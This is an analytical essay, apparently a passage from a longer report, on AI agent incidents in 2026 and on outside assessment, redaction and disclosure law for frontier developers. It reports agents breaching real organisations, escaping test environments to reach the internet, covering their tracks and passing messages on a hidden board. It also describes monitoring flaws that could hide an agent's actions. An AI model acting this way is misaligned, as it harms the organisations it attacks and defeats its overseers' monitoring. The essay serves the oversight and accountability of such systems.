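Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests, in some cases as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) explains that the tests were misconfigured. One model, Mythos 5, created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. If a breach from April first became public at the end of July, it went undisclosed for at least as long as the Medicare breach did.

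In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described halting its external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it stopped the activity most likely to cause another breach, but only after models had reached outside systems.

A smaller incident at OpenAI had a different cause from the Hugging Face attack. On 29 July, OpenAI learned from Irregular, a company that tests its models, that one of them had attacked a real website during an exercise. The model was told to attack a fictional target and believed it had no internet access. But the test environment was online by mistake, and the target happened to share its name with a real site. The main error was human, and checking the connection beforehand would have prevented it. The fault behind the Hugging Face attack, in which a model knows it has left its task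 and carries on, is harder to fix.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate what drove the model's behaviour in the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. Without such a log, we cannot tell whether the public incidents are typical, or whether one company has more incidents than another.

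### The August pause

The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August lasted two weeks and applied only to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them for escape routes. It acknowledged that the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays.

OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold. On 26 August it was still waiting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", and two days later it restarted the run. The company had been gathering evidence for weeks, so two days was not necessarily too short. But, as with Astra's safeguards, it had not published the standard that evidence had to meet.

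### Another escape in September

On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and, the same day, began a wider pause that also covered internal use of its frontier models.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. This is probably the best example of course correction in the episode, because OpenAI found a fault of the kind that had hurt Hugging Face and gave up a commercial launch before the public could use the model.

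The wider pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI had cut its training systems off from the internet and set teams of its own agents to attack them. According to results quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found ways to escape their isolated environments, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training.

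OpenAI found these holes by attacking itself, which is encouraging. But it had already spent its August pause strengthening and attacking the same kind of environment before restarting its largest run. The August work evidently missed a lot, which is a reason to doubt that the September work found everything.

OpenAI also limited its conclusion carefully, saying only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That doesn't rule out difficult routes, or routes where stopping the agent depends on a monitor raising the alarm and someone responding in time.

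The published evidence for restarting came from OpenAI. METR and Redwood had been asked to study the agents' behaviour in July, not whether OpenAI's repairs worked. In a separate pilot, assessors from the two groups worked inside OpenAI and found several weaknesses in its monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. But they examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this when they published their summary on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

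### Did the companies learn, or did the same thing happen again?

On a favourable reading, the companies found faults, stopped work and improved. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and nine to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack, but it responded to the September escape the same day. Its second pause was wider than its first, and it gave up a product launch. It also looked for past incidents that nobody had complained about. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

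This reading doesn't explain why OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, two days after finding that its agents had taken over an internal service, or why Australia had to wait a month for an email from OpenAI. By the time OpenAI sent that email, it had already called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised to handle incidents better.

On an unfavourable reading, outsiders had to raise the alarm and the same failure kept recurring. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in late May, in early July and again in September, each time after somebody had tried to confine them. The figure of 100 organisations also looks worse on this reading, because the problem had spread that far before OpenAI searched for it.

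The September incident was less serious than the one in July. In July, hundreds of agents spent days attacking another company, while in September OpenAI quickly contained one model with limited access. OpenAI had more capable models by then, so we might have expected something worse if its safeguards had not improved. Incidents may also seem to recur partly because companies that monitor more of their agents catch more of them misbehaving.

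The three known dates of unauthorised internet access were about two months apart on average. If such incidents happened at random at that rate, nearly 60% of months would pass without one, so an October with no incidents would be very weak evidence that the repairs had worked.

The companies seem to have behaved well once they understood what had happened, but to have taken too long to understand it. OpenAI became much better at stopping, but it has improved less at telling the people it has affected, which should be far easier than containing a swarm of agents.

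The delays did limited damage partly because the agents were trying to get test answers and health statistics, so new passwords and rebuilt servers could repair most of the harm. Agents that set out to destroy data could have done lasting harm well within nine days. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too gloomy, since the September escape was arguably another warning shot. If OpenAI's own testers found the next serious security hole before its agents used it against someone else, that would be a better sign of progress than a month without incidents.

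## What do outside assessors add, and what makes them independent?

OpenAI restarted its training in October 2026 based on its own evidence that its repairs had worked. An outside assessor can give a second opinion on a decision like that. The value of that opinion depends on what the assessor sees and how much power the company has over the assessor and the findings.

### What each kind of assessor sees

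Outside assessors can test how a model behaves before release, as METR did with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose. But METR could not tell from the model alone whether that reasoning was trustworthy, since training might, for instance, have taught GPT-5 to leave suspicious thoughts out. METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer, and the answers made METR more confident in its results, so its assessment depended partly on what OpenAI told it.

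A reviewer of a risk report sees the developer's argument, and sometimes the private evidence behind it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, though the risk might still have been very low. METR (2026) later published an updated review next to the original, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines.

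Reviewers who see only the developer's report can catch a bad inference but will probably miss a wrong number. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight".

An incident investigator sees records of real events. METR and Redwood Research learned from the agents' messages why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Nobody could have learned this by testing one agent at a time. But an investigation starts after the harm, and it usually answers only the questions in its terms of reference, which in this case did not cover OpenAI's repairs.

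An embedded assessor sees the company's daily work and can follow up on things an outsider would never know to ask about. METR and Redwood found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring this way, and nobody could have found them by questioning the model. But embedded assessors depend on the company for access, and they may come to share the views of the employees they work with.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, studied the risk that AI agents inside the companies would begin to operate outside their developers' control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Studying four companies over the same month makes it easier to see whether a weakness is peculiar to one company or common to the industry.

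That month ran from 16 February to 16 March. The year's first known break-in by AI agents happened in April, so even a careful assessment can be out of date within weeks.

### How sure can an audit be?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety. At the fourth level, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

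Suppose a company claims that it monitors all its AI agents. A first-level auditor might read the company's description of the monitor and try the monitor on some examples. A second-level auditor might also interview the staff who respond to alerts and pick its own sample from the company's records. A fourth-level auditor would have the much harder task of establishing that the records were complete and that no agents were running on computers the company had not disclosed.

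Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon. They recommend research and early trials for the third and fourth levels, because neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

The levels measure how sure an auditor can be, not how safe the company is. A fourth-level audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards were terrible. Because an audit describes the company at one time, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically once those assumptions fail. For example, a finding about a model's monitors might lapse when the company replaces the model.

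### Had Anthropic's research doubled in speed?

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows what an outside assessor can find when it has unusually good access, and how little of that the public may see.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research serves as an early warning. Its models meet the threshold if AI doubles the speed of progress. By the time they reach it, Anthropic plans to have made them harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It therefore matters a good deal whether the true speed-up is slightly less or slightly more than twofold.

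Anthropic said in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

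In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence accurately stated its best estimate, but it was a poor guide for readers because it left out the uncertainty. Suppose a bridge can carry 20 tonnes and an engineer thinks a lorry weighs about 19.7, give or take several tonnes. "Less than 20 tonnes" would accurately describe the estimate, but anyone deciding whether to let the lorry cross would want to know how uncertain it was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public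 report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Readers of the public report could not have discovered the difference in wording themselves, but they could have known about some of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

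### How METR arrived at "about two times"

METR published a second, longer study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of one person's time. METR held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI.

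The data covered models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026, known to METR only by codenames. Thezvi thinks these newer internal models rule out the view that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single large jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. With only the public models, one could still argue for that view.

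METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of two, so METR could not tell from the scores alone whether Anthropic had crossed it.

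METR then had to work out the cause, because the threshold concerns acceleration due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. 80,000 Hours notes that it began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Staff also described large gains from using Claude. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

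METR found such answers hard to interpret, and a factor of 12 for individuals is quite compatible with a factor of two for the company. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast, and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The time needed falls to

0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

of what it was, so the whole process goes twice as fast. People may also overestimate how much a tool helps them, particularly when their employer makes it.

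METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thought other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025.

### Reasons to doubt the estimate

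METR disclosed that its benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from every developer. One explanation for the difference is that the tests understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Suppose Anthropic's score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier progress was really worth 13.6 points a year, the ratio falls to 1.4. The other explanation is that rivals tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's models look worse by comparison than they are.

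The index also favours tasks that a computer can grade. Much of research is messier, and METR did not know whether Anthropic had sped up as much on that work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's team disagreed but settled on a doubling. That estimate could also be too low. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and that the index had sometimes lagged behind the models' real-world effects.

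Toby Ord, who helped devise the formula for flawed safety arguments, made the best objection to the published numbers. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off improvement. Allowing for that, Ord took the scores to show progress only about 1.4 times as fast, which would leave Anthropic well short of its threshold.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but only the main evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may be a good answer to Ord, but no one outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

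According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in its latest filing for a stock-market listing that it had now crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expected from its next models, and that it was evaluating the implications. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

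The filing is good evidence that METR was examining the right area, but it doesn't show that METR was right about July. Anthropic may have only approached the threshold in the summer and crossed it in the autumn. Even so, if Anthropic had treated "plausibly crossed" as crossed in August, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber rating, it would have begun to act on the warning about three months sooner.

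### The evidence that readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's two reports. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could state its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

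Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

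The argument about a road map is serious. If the report had explained exactly which uses of AI doubled the pace of research, rivals would surely have copied them. But the redactions that protect the public also protect Anthropic's business. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it would have wanted to keep such details from competitors even if publishing them posed no danger. An outsider cannot tell which reason lay behind any particular deletion.

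The redactions were a bigger problem because the evidence was unclear. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have combined it differently. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

How a company uses its rights can matter more than how broad they are. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, yet it removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. That review drew on a single internal report, so it probably contained fewer secrets. But even an unused veto can do harm if reviewers soften a criticism because they know the company could block it.

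A developer can have redacted findings checked without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and senior managers, and in some cases to a regulator. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic gave its reviewers both the redacted and unredacted drafts of that report. A reviewer with both drafts can at least judge whether the public one is misleading, which is how METR noticed the difference between "less than two" and "plausibly more".

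### Six people inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began a separate arrangement after its chief executive promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access.

| Tier | What the assessor may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
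| Second | More information | The assessor, though Anthropic may redact and the assessor may publicly dispute this |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff see | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is the only group in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, but they don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the part of the August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

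Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. This is better than a right to redact anything not already public, but how much better depends on whether the categories would cover the kind of evidence Anthropic withheld in November, such as its reasons for thinking that AI was speeding up its research.

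Anthropic did not offer these terms immediately. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed its own conditions: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

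Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize it. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of rotating inspectors and decades of established procedure. He argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would still leave some things unread. He nonetheless preferred the arrangement to having none. John Strand, who owns another security company, called it the best news he had seen all week.

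A small team can do useful work if it chooses the question. By concentrating on one question, a team of two and a half people found that Anthropic's public wording had understated its private view. But Krell is right that six people cannot check everything. A small team cannot certify the company as a whole, and would mislead people if it tried. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, METR's study had the deep access of the second level but not its breadth.

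The larger weakness in the comparison with banking is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decline to invite it again. METR is funded by donations and takes no pay from the companies it assesses, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which they measure model use. METR used Anthropic's tokens mostly to analyse the company's data. But METR exists to study frontier models and needs the companies' goodwill to do so, so it could lose more by offending them than a paid firm would by losing a fee.

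METR's record suggests that it does not just tell the companies it assesses what they want to hear. It criticised Anthropic's case in May and again in November, and Anthropic gave it more access in between. This is encouraging, but it covers only one assessor and one company, during a period when they were on good terms.

### Accenture and OpenAI's four assessors

Anthropic has also been arranging for Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate and attack its models. Accenture has a much more direct interest in Anthropic's success than METR does. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and sell services based on it to other businesses. If Faculty found that Claude was dangerous, that could hurt its parent company's sales.

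Financial auditors have faced similar conflicts of interest. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. In 2002 the United States barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between assessors and companies.

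Faculty may still test models very well. Testers' independence matters mainly when a company asks customers or the public to trust the results, because a company that hires testers to find faults it intends to fix already has good reason to want the truth. A reassuring report from Faculty should therefore count for less than the same report from someone with no stake in Claude, but if Faculty published a damaging finding, it would be especially credible.

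OpenAI made agreements on 16 November with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They have different skills. For example, Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, while Goodfire studies what happens inside models. Several assessors are better than one if they use different methods, because they are less likely to miss the same fault. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, chose its own assessors, and experts told Reuters that this worried them. The assessors also have different financial interests, since METR refuses pay from companies it assesses, while Goodfire is a business with investors.

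Choice is a problem even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five assessors are available and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If the company can keep asking until somebody approves, and publish only that opinion, its chance of getting a wrong approval is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Nobody has lied, but the public now sees an approval that is four times as likely to be wrong as any one assessor's. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A rule allowing all assessors to publish their findings would also help, because the company could no longer hide the refusals.

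### An experiment with factory auditors

An experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, provides evidence on what happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year trial with 473 factories there. They picked about half the factories at random, randomly assigned each of these an auditor, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they linked the auditors' pay to accuracy. The remaining factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

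Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The researchers' engineers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard.

Factories under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical gap between one factory and the average. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, presumably because they had the most to lose from an accurate report.

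Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more honestly under the new one. So the old system's bad results came at least partly from its incentives, not only from dishonest people entering the trade.

The trial is strong evidence about Gujarat's auditors, but we have to be careful about applying it to AI. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't cleanly separate the effect of random assignment from those of central payment and repeat measurements. Gujarat's auditors were also measuring a physical quantity against a legal limit, and a second engineer with the same equipment could show they were wrong. Nobody has an instrument that measures how much AI is speeding up research, and METR's own staff disagreed about the amount. A factory also had reason to fear the regulator who received the audit. METR takes no fee, so its position differs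 from that of a consultant whose income depends on pleasing factories.

Some of the remedies would still work for AI. AI companies could pay into a common fund, which an independent body could use to hire assessors and assign them to companies. Accenture's tie to Anthropic would then matter less, because the body could send Faculty to a different developer. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because it works when there are many interchangeable auditors and very few organisations can assess a frontier model.

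Repeat measurements look like the easiest part to adopt. In Gujarat, auditors knew that somebody might check their readings. At Anthropic, a second group could sign the same confidentiality terms as METR, examine a sample of the redacted evidence, and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion. Rivals would learn nothing about how to speed up their research, and readers would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgment.

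## What should a developer disclose, and who can hold it to account?

An outside assessor may see a developer's private evidence, but customers, voters and other companies have to rely on what the developer tells them. For years the developer could decide how much to tell them. The European Union and three American states have since passed laws that require some disclosure, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI, partly over what it had told the public about safety.

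### Reasons to disclose

Outsiders can find the mistakes in a risk assessment only if they can read it. Because the four physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider had published their phrase "a comfortable margin of error", Kent was able to object to it, and they withdrew it in response.

Disclosure also lets people protect themselves. Australia could not look for damage to its Medicare portal until OpenAI told it about the breach. If a hospital learns that new models can find flaws in old software, it can update its machines before attackers get hold of such a model.

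When a developer discloses a failure, others can learn from it without repeating it. For example, after one company reports that its agents were passing messages on a hidden board, every other company can search its own records for the same thing.

People cannot object to a risk that nobody has told them about. Publishing a risk gives voters and their representatives a claim they can dispute. It is not the same as getting consent, because a reader who dislikes the risk may have no way to avoid it.

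Some companies do all this voluntarily. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but finds that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. We should expect this when a company can decide what to publish after seeing the results.

### Reasons to hold back

Some facts are dangerous to publish. Reporting that a model can design a pathogen warns people of the danger, but including the design also tells them how to make it. Security researchers deal with a similar problem by telling a program's maker about a flaw first and the public after the maker has fixed it.

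Companies also have trade secrets to protect. If they had to publish their training methods, rivals could copy them for free, and companies would have less reason to invest in better ones. Anthropic made a similar argument on safety grounds when it redacted METR's reports, saying that the details would help others go faster. The argument is much stronger for methods than for results. A rival couldn't learn how to speed up its own research from the statement "AI has roughly doubled the speed of our research", although it might be encouraged to try.

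If a company publishes its exact test questions, later models may see the answers during training, which can make the test unreliable. The company can avoid this by publishing the type of test, the pass mark and the score, and giving the questions only to outside assessors.

These are good reasons not to tell everybody everything. They are rarely reasons to tell nobody.

### Who needs to know what?

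The public needs to know what the developer concluded, how sure it is, and what evidence would change its mind. For a model like Astra, a useful public report would give the capability threshold, the test scores, the pass mark for the safeguards, and the date the company chose that pass mark. It would not need to describe the software flaws the model found.

A regulator can see far more than the public can, because it can keep secrets and punish lies. It particularly needs evidence about models deployed internally, since the public may not know they exist. But a regulator can only use this evidence if it has staff who understand it, and a government office holding AI companies' secrets would attract spies.

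An organisation that a model has attacked needs to know when the model got in, which accounts it used and what it accessed or changed. The organisation needs this information within days, but can wait longer for the developer's explanation of why the model attacked.

Other developers mostly need an explanation of why an incident happened. OpenAI found that many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been working on tasks that may have had no solution. Another company could check its own tests for impossible tasks with little effort, and OpenAI would lose little by sharing what it found.

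### Four sets of rules

The California, New York and Illinois laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. The Act is binding, and companies can show that they comply by following its voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

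| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
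| Sent to the regulator | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California | Framework and model report |
| Outside checks | Developer describes any it uses | Developer describes any it uses | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
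| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. This rule is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing, but the developer is the first to decide what it needs to hide.

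The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The largest EU fine it could face would be $600 million. New York lawmakers cut their state's planned fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million in a later amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A finding that a company broke the law could still cost it more than the fine, since customers and investors would notice.

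### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having "no analog in California or New York law". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on the developer's premises and take no copies.

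Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Accenture's subsidiary Faculty might therefore be barred from auditing Anthropic because Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic, depending on how a court interpreted "financial interest". But developers will still choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed.

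The auditor checks only whether the developer followed the law, which largely means whether it followed its own safety framework and had good internal controls. A company that wrote a weak framework and followed it could pass the audit.

### Would these laws have covered the incidents of 2026?

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. The definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is hurt. It covers a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

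The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had no duty to report it under any of these laws. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks over the summer, which might count as deceiving the developer. OpenAI could argue that searching for test answers did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

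A compulsory report would also go to a state agency, which can keep it confidential. None of the three laws requires a developer whose model breaks into an organisation's systems to warn that organisation. Lawmakers could fix this by adding a duty to notify victims within, say, 72 hours. They could also ask for confidential reports of near misses.

### Licences, shields and voluntary promises

Other proposals focus on who does the checking. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state's Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or damaged property could then use the certificate as a defence. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by auditors. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed verification bodies.

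Licensing should improve the quality of assessments, because a government can take a licence away from a careless assessor, but it doesn't stop developers from choosing the most lenient licensed assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the rating agencies that graded their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed.

A certificate under SB 813 would at least require someone outside the company to look at the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would require less. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, so disclosure would replace liability. In the earlier example of a company that expected to lose $10 billion from a possible disaster,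 this exemption could cut the expected loss to nothing, and the company would then gain by releasing the model however likely the disaster was.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so the government cannot fine a company merely for breaking it. But a company that tells the public it is keeping a promise while breaking it may be deceiving its customers, which consumer law forbids.

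### Claims that can turn out to be false

A published judgement helps to hold a developer to account only if somebody could later show that it was wrong. "The remaining risk is acceptable" can hardly ever be proved wrong, because it states no checkable facts. OpenAI, by contrast, forecast how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser as a calculator. The real rate was far higher, so everyone could see that the forecast had failed, and researchers could look for the reason.

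A single probability forecast is hard to judge. If a company gives an incident a 10% chance and the incident happens, the company has not necessarily made a mistake. But if it makes 20 such forecasts, about two of the incidents should happen. If ten do, its estimates are far too low. This is a good reason for developers to publish many predictions about minor incidents as well as a few about disasters.

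All three state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The exception is necessary because developers would otherwise be afraid to predict anything. The laws also let the state fine a large developer that does not follow its own safety framework.

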